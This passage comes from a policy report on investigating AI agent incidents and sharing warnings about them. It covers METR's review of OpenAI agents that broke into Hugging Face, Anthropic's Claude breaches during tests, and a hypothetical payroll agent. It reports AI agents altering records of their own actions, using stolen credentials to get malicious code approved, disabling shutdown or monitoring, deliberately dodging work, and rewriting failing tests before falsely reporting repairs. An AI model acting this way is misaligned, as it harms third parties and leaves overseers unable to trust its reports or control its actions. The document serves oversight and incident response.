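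OpenAI added the last of these. The agreement left out three of METR's own questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how training had produced the behavior. It also left out the safeguards, OpenAI's internal investigation and the company's planned repairs.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could describe the terms in general and say whether important information was missing, and they report that nothing important is missing beyond the gaps they identify. One gap is how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The investigators could read the prototype's reasoning, but they couldn't run it to test whether small changes to its situation changed its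 behavior, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers.

Three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, which was more than they could read themselves. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, do most of the reading, and they checked excerpts by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

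The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch a reader lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if one had.

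They add that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Future investigators could give some of the reading to another company's model, and could plant passages with known answers to test whether the models find them. Using a different model does not guarantee that problems will be caught, however. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the worst one because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

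### What altered transcripts mean for evidence

OpenAI's agents altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, or 96 clear cases. The true share is probably a little higher, because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. All the alterations they saw were small and obvious tests.

A small test is easy to spot, but a successful cover-up might not be. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would have had to improve a great deal to get from small tests to a successful cover-up, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up. None did. This is a good reason to trust the main story of the Hugging Face intrusion, which rests on many transcripts that agree with each other, but a weaker reason to trust any one transcript as proof that an agent did not do something.

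The most reliable facts are therefore those that an outside record confirms, such as when the intrusion ended. The transcripts indicate that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on July 13, and Hugging Face independently reports cutting them off that day.

By July 19, agents had administrator rights over the computers that ran the message board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators think this unlikely, because they saw agents try and fail to delete messages and saw little reason for them to do so. An earlier copy would have left less doubt. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence.

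### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics argued online that no other industry would call this inquiry an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, could strike out text, and can decline to invite the same people next time. It also got credit for openness. Some critics thought the team was far too small and could not see why the inquiry excluded the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

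The investigators partly concede the point about incentives. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than a hundred.

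On the other hand, the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the company provided more data when the investigators complained that they had too little. The terms seem to have restricted what the investigators could ask much more than what they could conclude. That is still a serious limit, because other developers would most want to know why OpenAI missed the warnings of May and June and resumed testing.

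The terms of METR's other work vary a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. A receiving body should insist on at least the second arrangement, because with a veto the public may never learn that an investigation took place.

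### The inquiry at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its incidents too. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The investigation will initially run for eight weeks, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. These terms are considerably better than those at OpenAI, where the first plan allowed two days and a fixed range of dates.

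Preparing for the inquiry uncovered the fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. This brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

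METR's list of publications had no report on these incidents as of November 23. The agreement allows extensions, so the wait does not indicate a problem, but the only detailed account of Claude's motives still comes from Anthropic. Anthropic said that Irregular, which built the faulty tests, was also investigating. Both companies have a stake in how blame is divided between the test setup and the model, so METR's findings will be more credible than either of theirs.

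### Misalignment or mistake

Suppose a developer catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was trying to make a slow program faster, a filter that asks a person to approve every deletion should be enough, but a model trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who have published a paper on the subject, uses this example to introduce model forensics, the work of finding out why a model did something harmful. The post calls a bad action misalignment if the model took it knowing that it went against the user's intent, and a mistake if the model did not realize that it was causing harm.

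The post lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one experiment, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and the behavior disappeared when researchers told them which took priority. In another, DeepSeek R1 seemed to be failing a test on purpose. It had often interpreted a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

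One of the paper's cases resembles that of the payroll agent. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the file. The model was supposed to fix the errors first, but in 13% of runs it found a workaround that broke its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work.

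The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, they expected it to use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood, they expected that, when asked about the same situation as an outsider, it would sometimes say the errors need not be fixed. It never said this. They concluded that the workaround was deliberate.

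They then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, reasoning that a model that knew this would choose a narrow review more often after using the workaround. The model did not choose a narrow review more often, and they concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

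The researchers acknowledge that the second conclusion is weaker than the first. The model may have recognized the test or found the choice confusing. It could also have known it was breaking the rules and not tried to hide it.

This kind of work needs many runs. Suppose an investigator halves the number of errors and expects workarounds to fall from 13% to 6%. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 100, or about 4.1 percentage points, so a seven-point drop could easily be chance. With 500 runs of each, the standard error is about 1.8 points and the drop would be convincing. Someone who can only read transcripts can't run these experiments. The finding that OpenAI's agents were trying to fool the scorer therefore rests on the agents' own writing, which was extensive and quite consistent, but no experiment on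 the main model tested it.

Anthropic could experiment on its own models. Its researchers restarted the incidents from chosen points, changed the evidence that Claude saw, and watched what it did next. The results separated three cases that had looked alike:

- **Claude Mythos 5**, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
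- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.
- **The internal research model** had stopped when it realized that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

A clear statement of which systems are off limits might therefore have helped a great deal with Opus 4.7 and much less with Mythos 5. The third result shows the risk of relying on a single transcript, since anyone who had read only the original run would have thought the model more restrained than it usually is.

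Forensic investigators depend on the developer having saved the message history and a copy of the files as they were, and having kept the model in a state in which they can run it. Even then, it may be impossible to recreate external websites that the model used. OpenAI had good reason to lock its prototype away after the intrusion, but it could have let the investigators use it in a sealed environment.

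### Invitation, audit or subpoena

Both METR inquiries took place because a company agreed to them. Voluntary agreement is the quickest way to start an inquiry, and it gives investigators willing help from engineers, nine of whom spoke to the team at OpenAI. But a company can decline. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify on September 30 and that he did not come, according to its chairman. Congress can issue subpoenas, but The Next Web reported in August that its response had consisted only of letters, requests and a stalled bill, and that every fact lawmakers were asking about had come from the companies' own blog posts.

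Audits are meant to happen whether or not anything has gone wrong. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the steps are voluntary, though the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire their auditors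 by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

An auditor could have asked OpenAI in the spring whether agents that were supposed to be isolated could reach a shared service, and who would stop a test if they did. Those questions might have done more good than any later investigation. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. American accounting had a similar weakness. After Enron collapsed in 2001 despite clean opinions from an auditor it paid, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. Trump has suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the AI accord, which could play a similar role if it gets access to the auditors' work. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028.

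Some critics of the OpenAI inquiry want compulsory investigations like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can take custody of wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers but may not send lawyers or vote on the conclusions. Federal law bars the board's final reports from damages suits but lets courts use its investigators' factual reports.

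An AI version would depend on a reporting scheme to learn about incidents, because people notice a plane crash but not every intrusion by an agent. Subpoenas also can't recover records that were never made or no longer exist, such as deleted transcripts. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight because Boeing's factory had not reinstalled four bolts. Boeing had no record of the work, and the factory's security video had been recorded over.

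The United States has tried something like this for computer security. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB but without subpoena power. The board investigated a Chinese theft of American officials' email from Microsoft. Microsoft had published a likely cause, later admitted to the board that it had no proof, and corrected its statement only after the board questioned it repeatedly. Even a weak board can get a company to correct the record, much as preparing for METR led Anthropic to find its fourth incident. But the department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during another investigation. A new agency would need a law that makes it harder to shut down.

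The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to such an agency today. It can demand documents, and the AI Act lets it examine a model directly and appoint independent experts to do so. Its weak point is the exemption for research and testing. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over records. On September 29 a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face intrusion, asking for an injunction rather than money. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask for internal documents, though a court may keep them confidential.

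The main argument against compulsion is that companies will report less if a report can lead to an investigation. Aviation deals with this by using the NTSB for accidents and NASA's confidential system for most other events. An AI scheme could do the same, leaving near misses to voluntary review unless a developer has hidden something.

### Which check for which report

No investigator could examine every report as thoroughly as the Hugging Face case. Suppose a body has twelve investigators in teams of three, and each team needs two months per case. It could finish 24 cases a year, and at $400,000 per case, the computing alone would cost $9.6 million. By comparison, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by late September.

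| Check | Who does it | Reports that need it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | The receiving body's staff | Every notice and report | Gym booking assistant; German-language wiki |
| Audit | An outside auditor who picks the sample | Quarterly counts | A developer's claim that it found no intrusions in a million runs |
| Technical review | Researchers chosen by the receiving body | Other companies need the explanation or the fix, and only the developer can vouch for it | Claude and Gemini in Irregular's tests; Medicare portal; payroll agent, once several customers have the fault |
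| Compulsory investigation | An agency with subpoena power | Serious harm to outsiders; agents that altered records or disabled monitoring; a dispute that only the developer's records can settle; refusal of a review | Hugging Face; RubyGems |

For a desk check, staff look for matching traces in other reports, ask the affected organization whether its logs match the report, and ask what evidence supports each entry marked "known". They should not try to determine the motive. In the gym case, the booking system's log would probably be enough for this check.

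The RubyGems incident did less measurable damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, but it belongs in the last row because only OpenAI's transcripts, if they still exist, could show whether the company's agents tried to steal users' access keys.

Until a legislature creates an agency, the scheme can write some of that agency's powers into its membership contract. Members would agree in advance that the receiving body picks the investigators, and that the investigators choose the questions and the dates. Developers would keep the transcripts and a working copy of the model. They could redact trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details, but the investigators could say what kind of information was missing, and nobody could veto publication. A developer is more likely to accept these terms before an incident than in the week after one.

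## Passing warnings to those who can act

When an ISAC circulates a malicious address, its members can block it, but a warning about the payroll agent contains nothing to block. How recipients can use it depends on who they are. The payroll company can lock its test files, a rival developer can search its own transcripts for the same trick, and an underpaid employee can ask for a recalculation. A single alert would leave out details that some recipients need and include details that others shouldn't have.

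### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | Possible action | Minimum content | Useful within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected third party | Close the access, replace credentials, check for damage | System entered, times, accounts and addresses used, what the agent took or changed, whether it may still have access | Hours |
| Supplier of test environments | Fix the fault, alert other customers | Environment and version, the faulty setting, dates of the runs | About a day, since other customers may be testing |
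| Deployer | Cut permissions, change version, recheck past work | Product, version, circumstances, a way to check, a temporary precaution | The time until it next relies on the agent's work |
| Another developer | Search its own records for the same conduct | The conduct, the conditions, and how to search for it | Days or weeks, before old transcripts expire |
| Government | Protect its systems, warn others, act against the developer | Who is affected, whether the conduct continues, what the developer has done | A day for an emergency, otherwise a week |
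| Public | Check accounts, ask questions, analyze the case | Product, behavior, who may be affected, what to do | Days or weeks, once victims have closed the access |

An organization whose systems an agent has entered can often act without knowing anything about AI. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Claude got in through common weaknesses such as weak passwords and services that required no login. These are quick to fix. Checking for damage is more urgent, because many organizations delete server logs after a few months. A notice that arrives after 84 days, as in the Medicare case, still lets the recipient fix the weakness, but it may come too late to establish what the agent did. The notice should begin with the fact that an AI agent has already entered the recipient's systems, so that nobody mistakes it for a routine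 vulnerability report.

Knowing what an AI system did is more useful to another developer than knowing what caused it. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 contained little technical detail, yet Anthropic began searching its records two days later. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that its own incidents came from a failure of containment, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw. A warning limited to that flaw would have given Anthropic nothing to fix, but Anthropic could look for agents that had reached the internet from supposedly closed tests.

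A better warning would also explain how to search, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its wider search looked for signs such as public internet addresses and included training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Another developer could copy this method without learning anything confidential about Claude.

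A deployer needs a temporary precaution more than an explanation. If the payroll company pays wages on the last day of the month, a warning on the 28th gives it time to recheck the overtime program, but if the warning came on the 2nd of the next month, it would have to correct everyone's pay. Going back to an older version of the agent helps only if somebody has tested that version for the same fault.

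The difficulty in warning governments is finding an agency that can act on the warning. Arnold and Llerena argue that information is worth only as much as the actions it leads to, and that a report to a state agency with limited authority achieves little. They criticize some state laws, such as Illinois's, for restricting what agencies may share from assessments of companies' internal use of AI.

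The general public is the group least able to act on most of these warnings. On September 16, OpenAI published six reports about models that had tried to hide mistakes, invent data or act without permission, all during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. An ordinary ChatGPT user could do little in response. But competitors and researchers read public reports too. Arnold and Llerena credit outsiders, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with many of the best questions about the Hugging Face intrusion. People whose own data is involved, such as the users whose images OpenAI's agents posted online, need a direct message rather than a public report.

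### Could a warning have prevented a later incident?

Irregular tested models for at least four developers in 2026. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all involved in breaches during its tests. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular also serves governments, so a warning about a fault in its test environments should reach those governments too. Nothing public suggests that a government's tests had the same fault.

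An early warning might have prevented the later incidents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, during an Irregular test that was online by mistake. The other Claude incidents began in April, and Gemini's followed in May. If someone had told Irregular in January, it would have had about three months to check its environments before the April runs. But Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, so there was no warning to pass on. Google's test also may not have had exactly the same misconfiguration.

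Other pairs of incidents give a similar picture:

- **Hugging Face, May and July.** A warning about the repository that OpenAI's agents created with found login tokens would have given Hugging Face six weeks to search for exposed tokens and cancel them. This is the strongest case for prevention, because the dates allow it and agents exploited the same weakness in July. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the event at the time.
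- **Visa applications, May and August.** Anthropic's model filed real applications in both months after a practice form failed to load. An alert in May could have led Anthropic to repair the form or block the State Department's website before August.
- **RubyGems and the Medicare portal.** The packages appeared in May, five weeks before an OpenAI agent entered the portal. If RubyGems had asked OpenAI about the packages with "oai" in their names, the company might have investigated sooner. Whether that would have protected the portal is doubtful, since in July OpenAI resumed testing even after its own staff had found agents in control of the package service.
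- **OpenAI and Anthropic.** OpenAI's disclosure in July could not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, which had already happened. It led to their discovery.

In most of these cases, detection was the missing step, so a faster mailing list would not have helped. The message board was an exception because OpenAI staff knew about it from late May, but they did not understand it well enough to warn even their own leaders.

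The searches and notices that followed OpenAI's announcement are stronger evidence for circulating warnings, because at least two organizations learned from them that an agent had been in their systems.

### Why removing names protects so little

Suppose an ISAC has 4,000 member banks and sends out an anonymous warning with two details that each fit half of them. About 1,000 banks could be the source. With five AI developers, the same two details leave about one. A competitor can narrow the list further by ruling itself out. If a warning reported only that "a developer" had a model that attacked a real company in one of Irregular's tests, each of the four customers named above would be left with three candidates, even if the warning included no details about the model.

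Anonymity is also wrong for some recipients. The payroll company can't act on a warning about an unnamed coding agent, and a victim needs to know whom to call. Hiding the name makes sense mainly when the recipient is another developer and the product isn't used outside the company that built it.

Delayed release protects launch plans and gives companies time to repair software flaws. But if OpenAI had waited 90 days, a common limit for vulnerability reports, Anthropic would have begun its search on about October 19, and the organizations that Claude had entered would probably have stayed unaware for three more months.

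**Pooled figures** can still reveal information about individual companies. If five developers together report 60 intrusions in a quarter, the one that had 25 knows that its competitors together had 35. Government statisticians often withhold a total when one or two companies account for most of it, and a body with five large members would have to do so constantly. The figures also need common definitions. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI counts users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential". These measures overlap but can't be added together. A government can learn from pooled figures that a problem is growing, but engineers need more detail to fix it.

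**A trusted analyst** sees the original report, questions the developer, and writes a different version for each recipient. The analyst can also ask members a question instead of describing the incident, for example whether any agent in a sealed test has contacted a public internet address since January. That question would have been enough to start Anthropic's search, and it reveals only that someone's agent probably made such contact, though members may still guess whose. The arrangement also depends heavily on the analyst's discretion, and leaking the original reports would do more damage than leaking any single warning.

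The analyst is the best choice for passing warnings between developers, and pooled figures are best for the quarterly counts. It makes sense to delay particular details, such as an unrepaired flaw or a release date, but seldom the whole warning.

### One warning in three versions

Here is how an analyst might warn people about the payroll agent, using the Traffic Light labels. The details are invented.

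- **TLP:RED**, to two named engineers at the developer and the outside researcher checking the repair: With the attached prompt, version 4.2 rewrote a failing test in 6 of 20 attempts. The attached transcript shows the same conduct at the payroll company. Run both cases at least 100 times on the retrained model before releasing it.
- **TLP:AMBER**, to companies that run the agent: Version 4.2 may change a failing test so that any result passes, and then report a completed repair. Several customers that let the agent edit its own tests have had this problem. Lock the test files today. List every test the agent has changed, restore the originals and run them again. Tell the analyst what you find, even if it is nothing.
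- **TLP:CLEAR**, to everyone: Version 4.2 of this coding agent sometimes reports repairs that it has not made. Companies that use it should recheck its work. If your pay looks wrong, ask your employer whether anyone has used the agent on its payroll software.

AMBER would let the payroll company tell the employers whose payroll it runs, because they are its clients, but AMBER+STRICT would not. The employees are not its clients, so they would have to wait for the CLEAR version.

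That wait could be long if the developer controlled the labels, as the source of a warning normally does. A developer could mark everything RED and still comply with the protocol. Members should therefore agree in advance that, for any product in use, the analyst will issue an AMBER version within two days of checking a report and a CLEAR version within 30 days. The developer could still object to particular details.

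### Details that help attackers

The exact prompt appears only in the RED version because an attacker could add the same wording to a shared software project, causing the agent to disable the test that should catch the attacker's malicious code. Deployers can protect themselves without the prompt, since locking the test files works whatever triggers the behavior. The AMBER version goes to hundreds of recipients, so the analyst should write it on the assumption that an attacker will eventually read it.

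Software companies often don't disclose a flaw until they have a fix. Waiting is harder to justify when the flaw is in a model's behavior, because retraining may take months and may not work. Deployers would keep relying on the model's false reports until then, so they need to know what precautions to take before a fix exists.

An organization with a weak password should be warned first. Wider warnings should not name it at least until it has closed the access, because a second intruder might otherwise get in the same way the agent did. The general advice to change weak passwords can go out immediately, since criminals already know about weak passwords and withholding the advice would protect nobody.

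### Warnings between governments

An agent can break into systems in another country without anyone planning it, and that country may mistake the intrusion for espionage. Hugging Face could not tell a runaway test from a criminal attack, and a foreign defense ministry would have even more reason to suspect hostile intent.

On September 20, 2026, just after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). By September 26, both governments had announced an agreement to set up a channel. In their statements, the United States described it as a channel for "SI incidents" and China described it as one for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

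The United States and China seem to have agreed on the channel before deciding how it would work. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification process as something Bessent planned to propose. The talks had covered uncontrolled agents as well as cyber and biological threats from non-state groups, so misbehavior is at least part of the subject. Bessent thought one incident had helped persuade China of the danger. By his account, the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

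In a November 10 speech, Bessent described the channel as a way for each country to warn the other promptly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). He gave no starting date and no details of how the governments would handle alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, with disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The channel does not appear to have opened by early December.

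Mistrust is the obvious obstacle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions American accusations of AI theft as one source of it. A government caught spying could claim that an AI agent had escaped from a test, and a government that received an honest notice might not believe it. The notice should therefore include details the recipient can check independently, such as the addresses the agent used and the times it connected. Another obstacle is that sending a notice reveals what the sender's models can do. Neither government can send one until a developer tells it what happened.

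"Serious" will need a definition too. Gomez and colleagues' criteria are a starting point. They ask whether containing an incident requires help from other countries, and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. They judge permanence by considering in turn whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems, and repair the effects on society. An American agent loose in a Chinese power company's network would qualify for an alert. The payroll agent would not, even if a Chinese company used it, so that company would have to get the ordinary warning to deployers some other way.

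On paper, Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have a confidentiality arrangement with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office will receive reports that matter to American security. They have in mind documents like OpenAI's report on Hugging Face. With an arrangement in place, an American regulator might learn details that no American law required the company to give it, and the federal government could get a report on internal use more easily from the EU than from Illinois.

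The article has limits as a warning system. Somebody has to negotiate the arrangement first. An ISAC or a nonprofit is not a regulator, and it is unclear whether NIST would count as one. The information stays confidential, so it would not reach Hugging Face, let alone the gym. Regulators would still need the developer's permission, or another legal basis, before using it to warn companies.

### Measuring whether warnings work

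Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second among their priorities in importance but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. A scheme's funders will therefore want evidence of results. The number of warnings sent is poor evidence, because staff can increase it by sending lower-quality warnings.

Time to notify is more useful if the scheme divides it into stages. In the Medicare case, recording only the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email would have missed the 55 days before the discovery and the 12 days Services Australia then took to ask for details. The scheme should publish the slowest cases alongside the median, because quick notices about trivial events will otherwise hide the slow ones. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had rated two new incidents "critical" but had not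 discovered or disclosed them until months afterward.

The scheme should also ask every recipient, perhaps after 30 days, whether it searched, what it found and what it changed. Suppose 200 deployers receive the payroll warning, 120 reply, and 45 of those have cut the agent's permissions or made another change. The share of all recipients that made a change is then between 22.5%, if none of the 80 that didn't reply did so, and 62.5%, if all of them did. Staff can narrow that range by telephoning a random sample of the 80. They should separately count companies that searched and found nothing, since those companies used the warning even though they had nothing to change.

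Some changes will have several causes. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring, hardened its test environments and tightened its training controls after its incidents. OpenAI's announcement contributed to these changes, but Anthropic might have made some of them anyway. A stricter measure of a warning is whether the problem recurs. The payroll warning has failed, however quickly it arrived, if companies that received it go on finding altered tests as often as companies that didn't.
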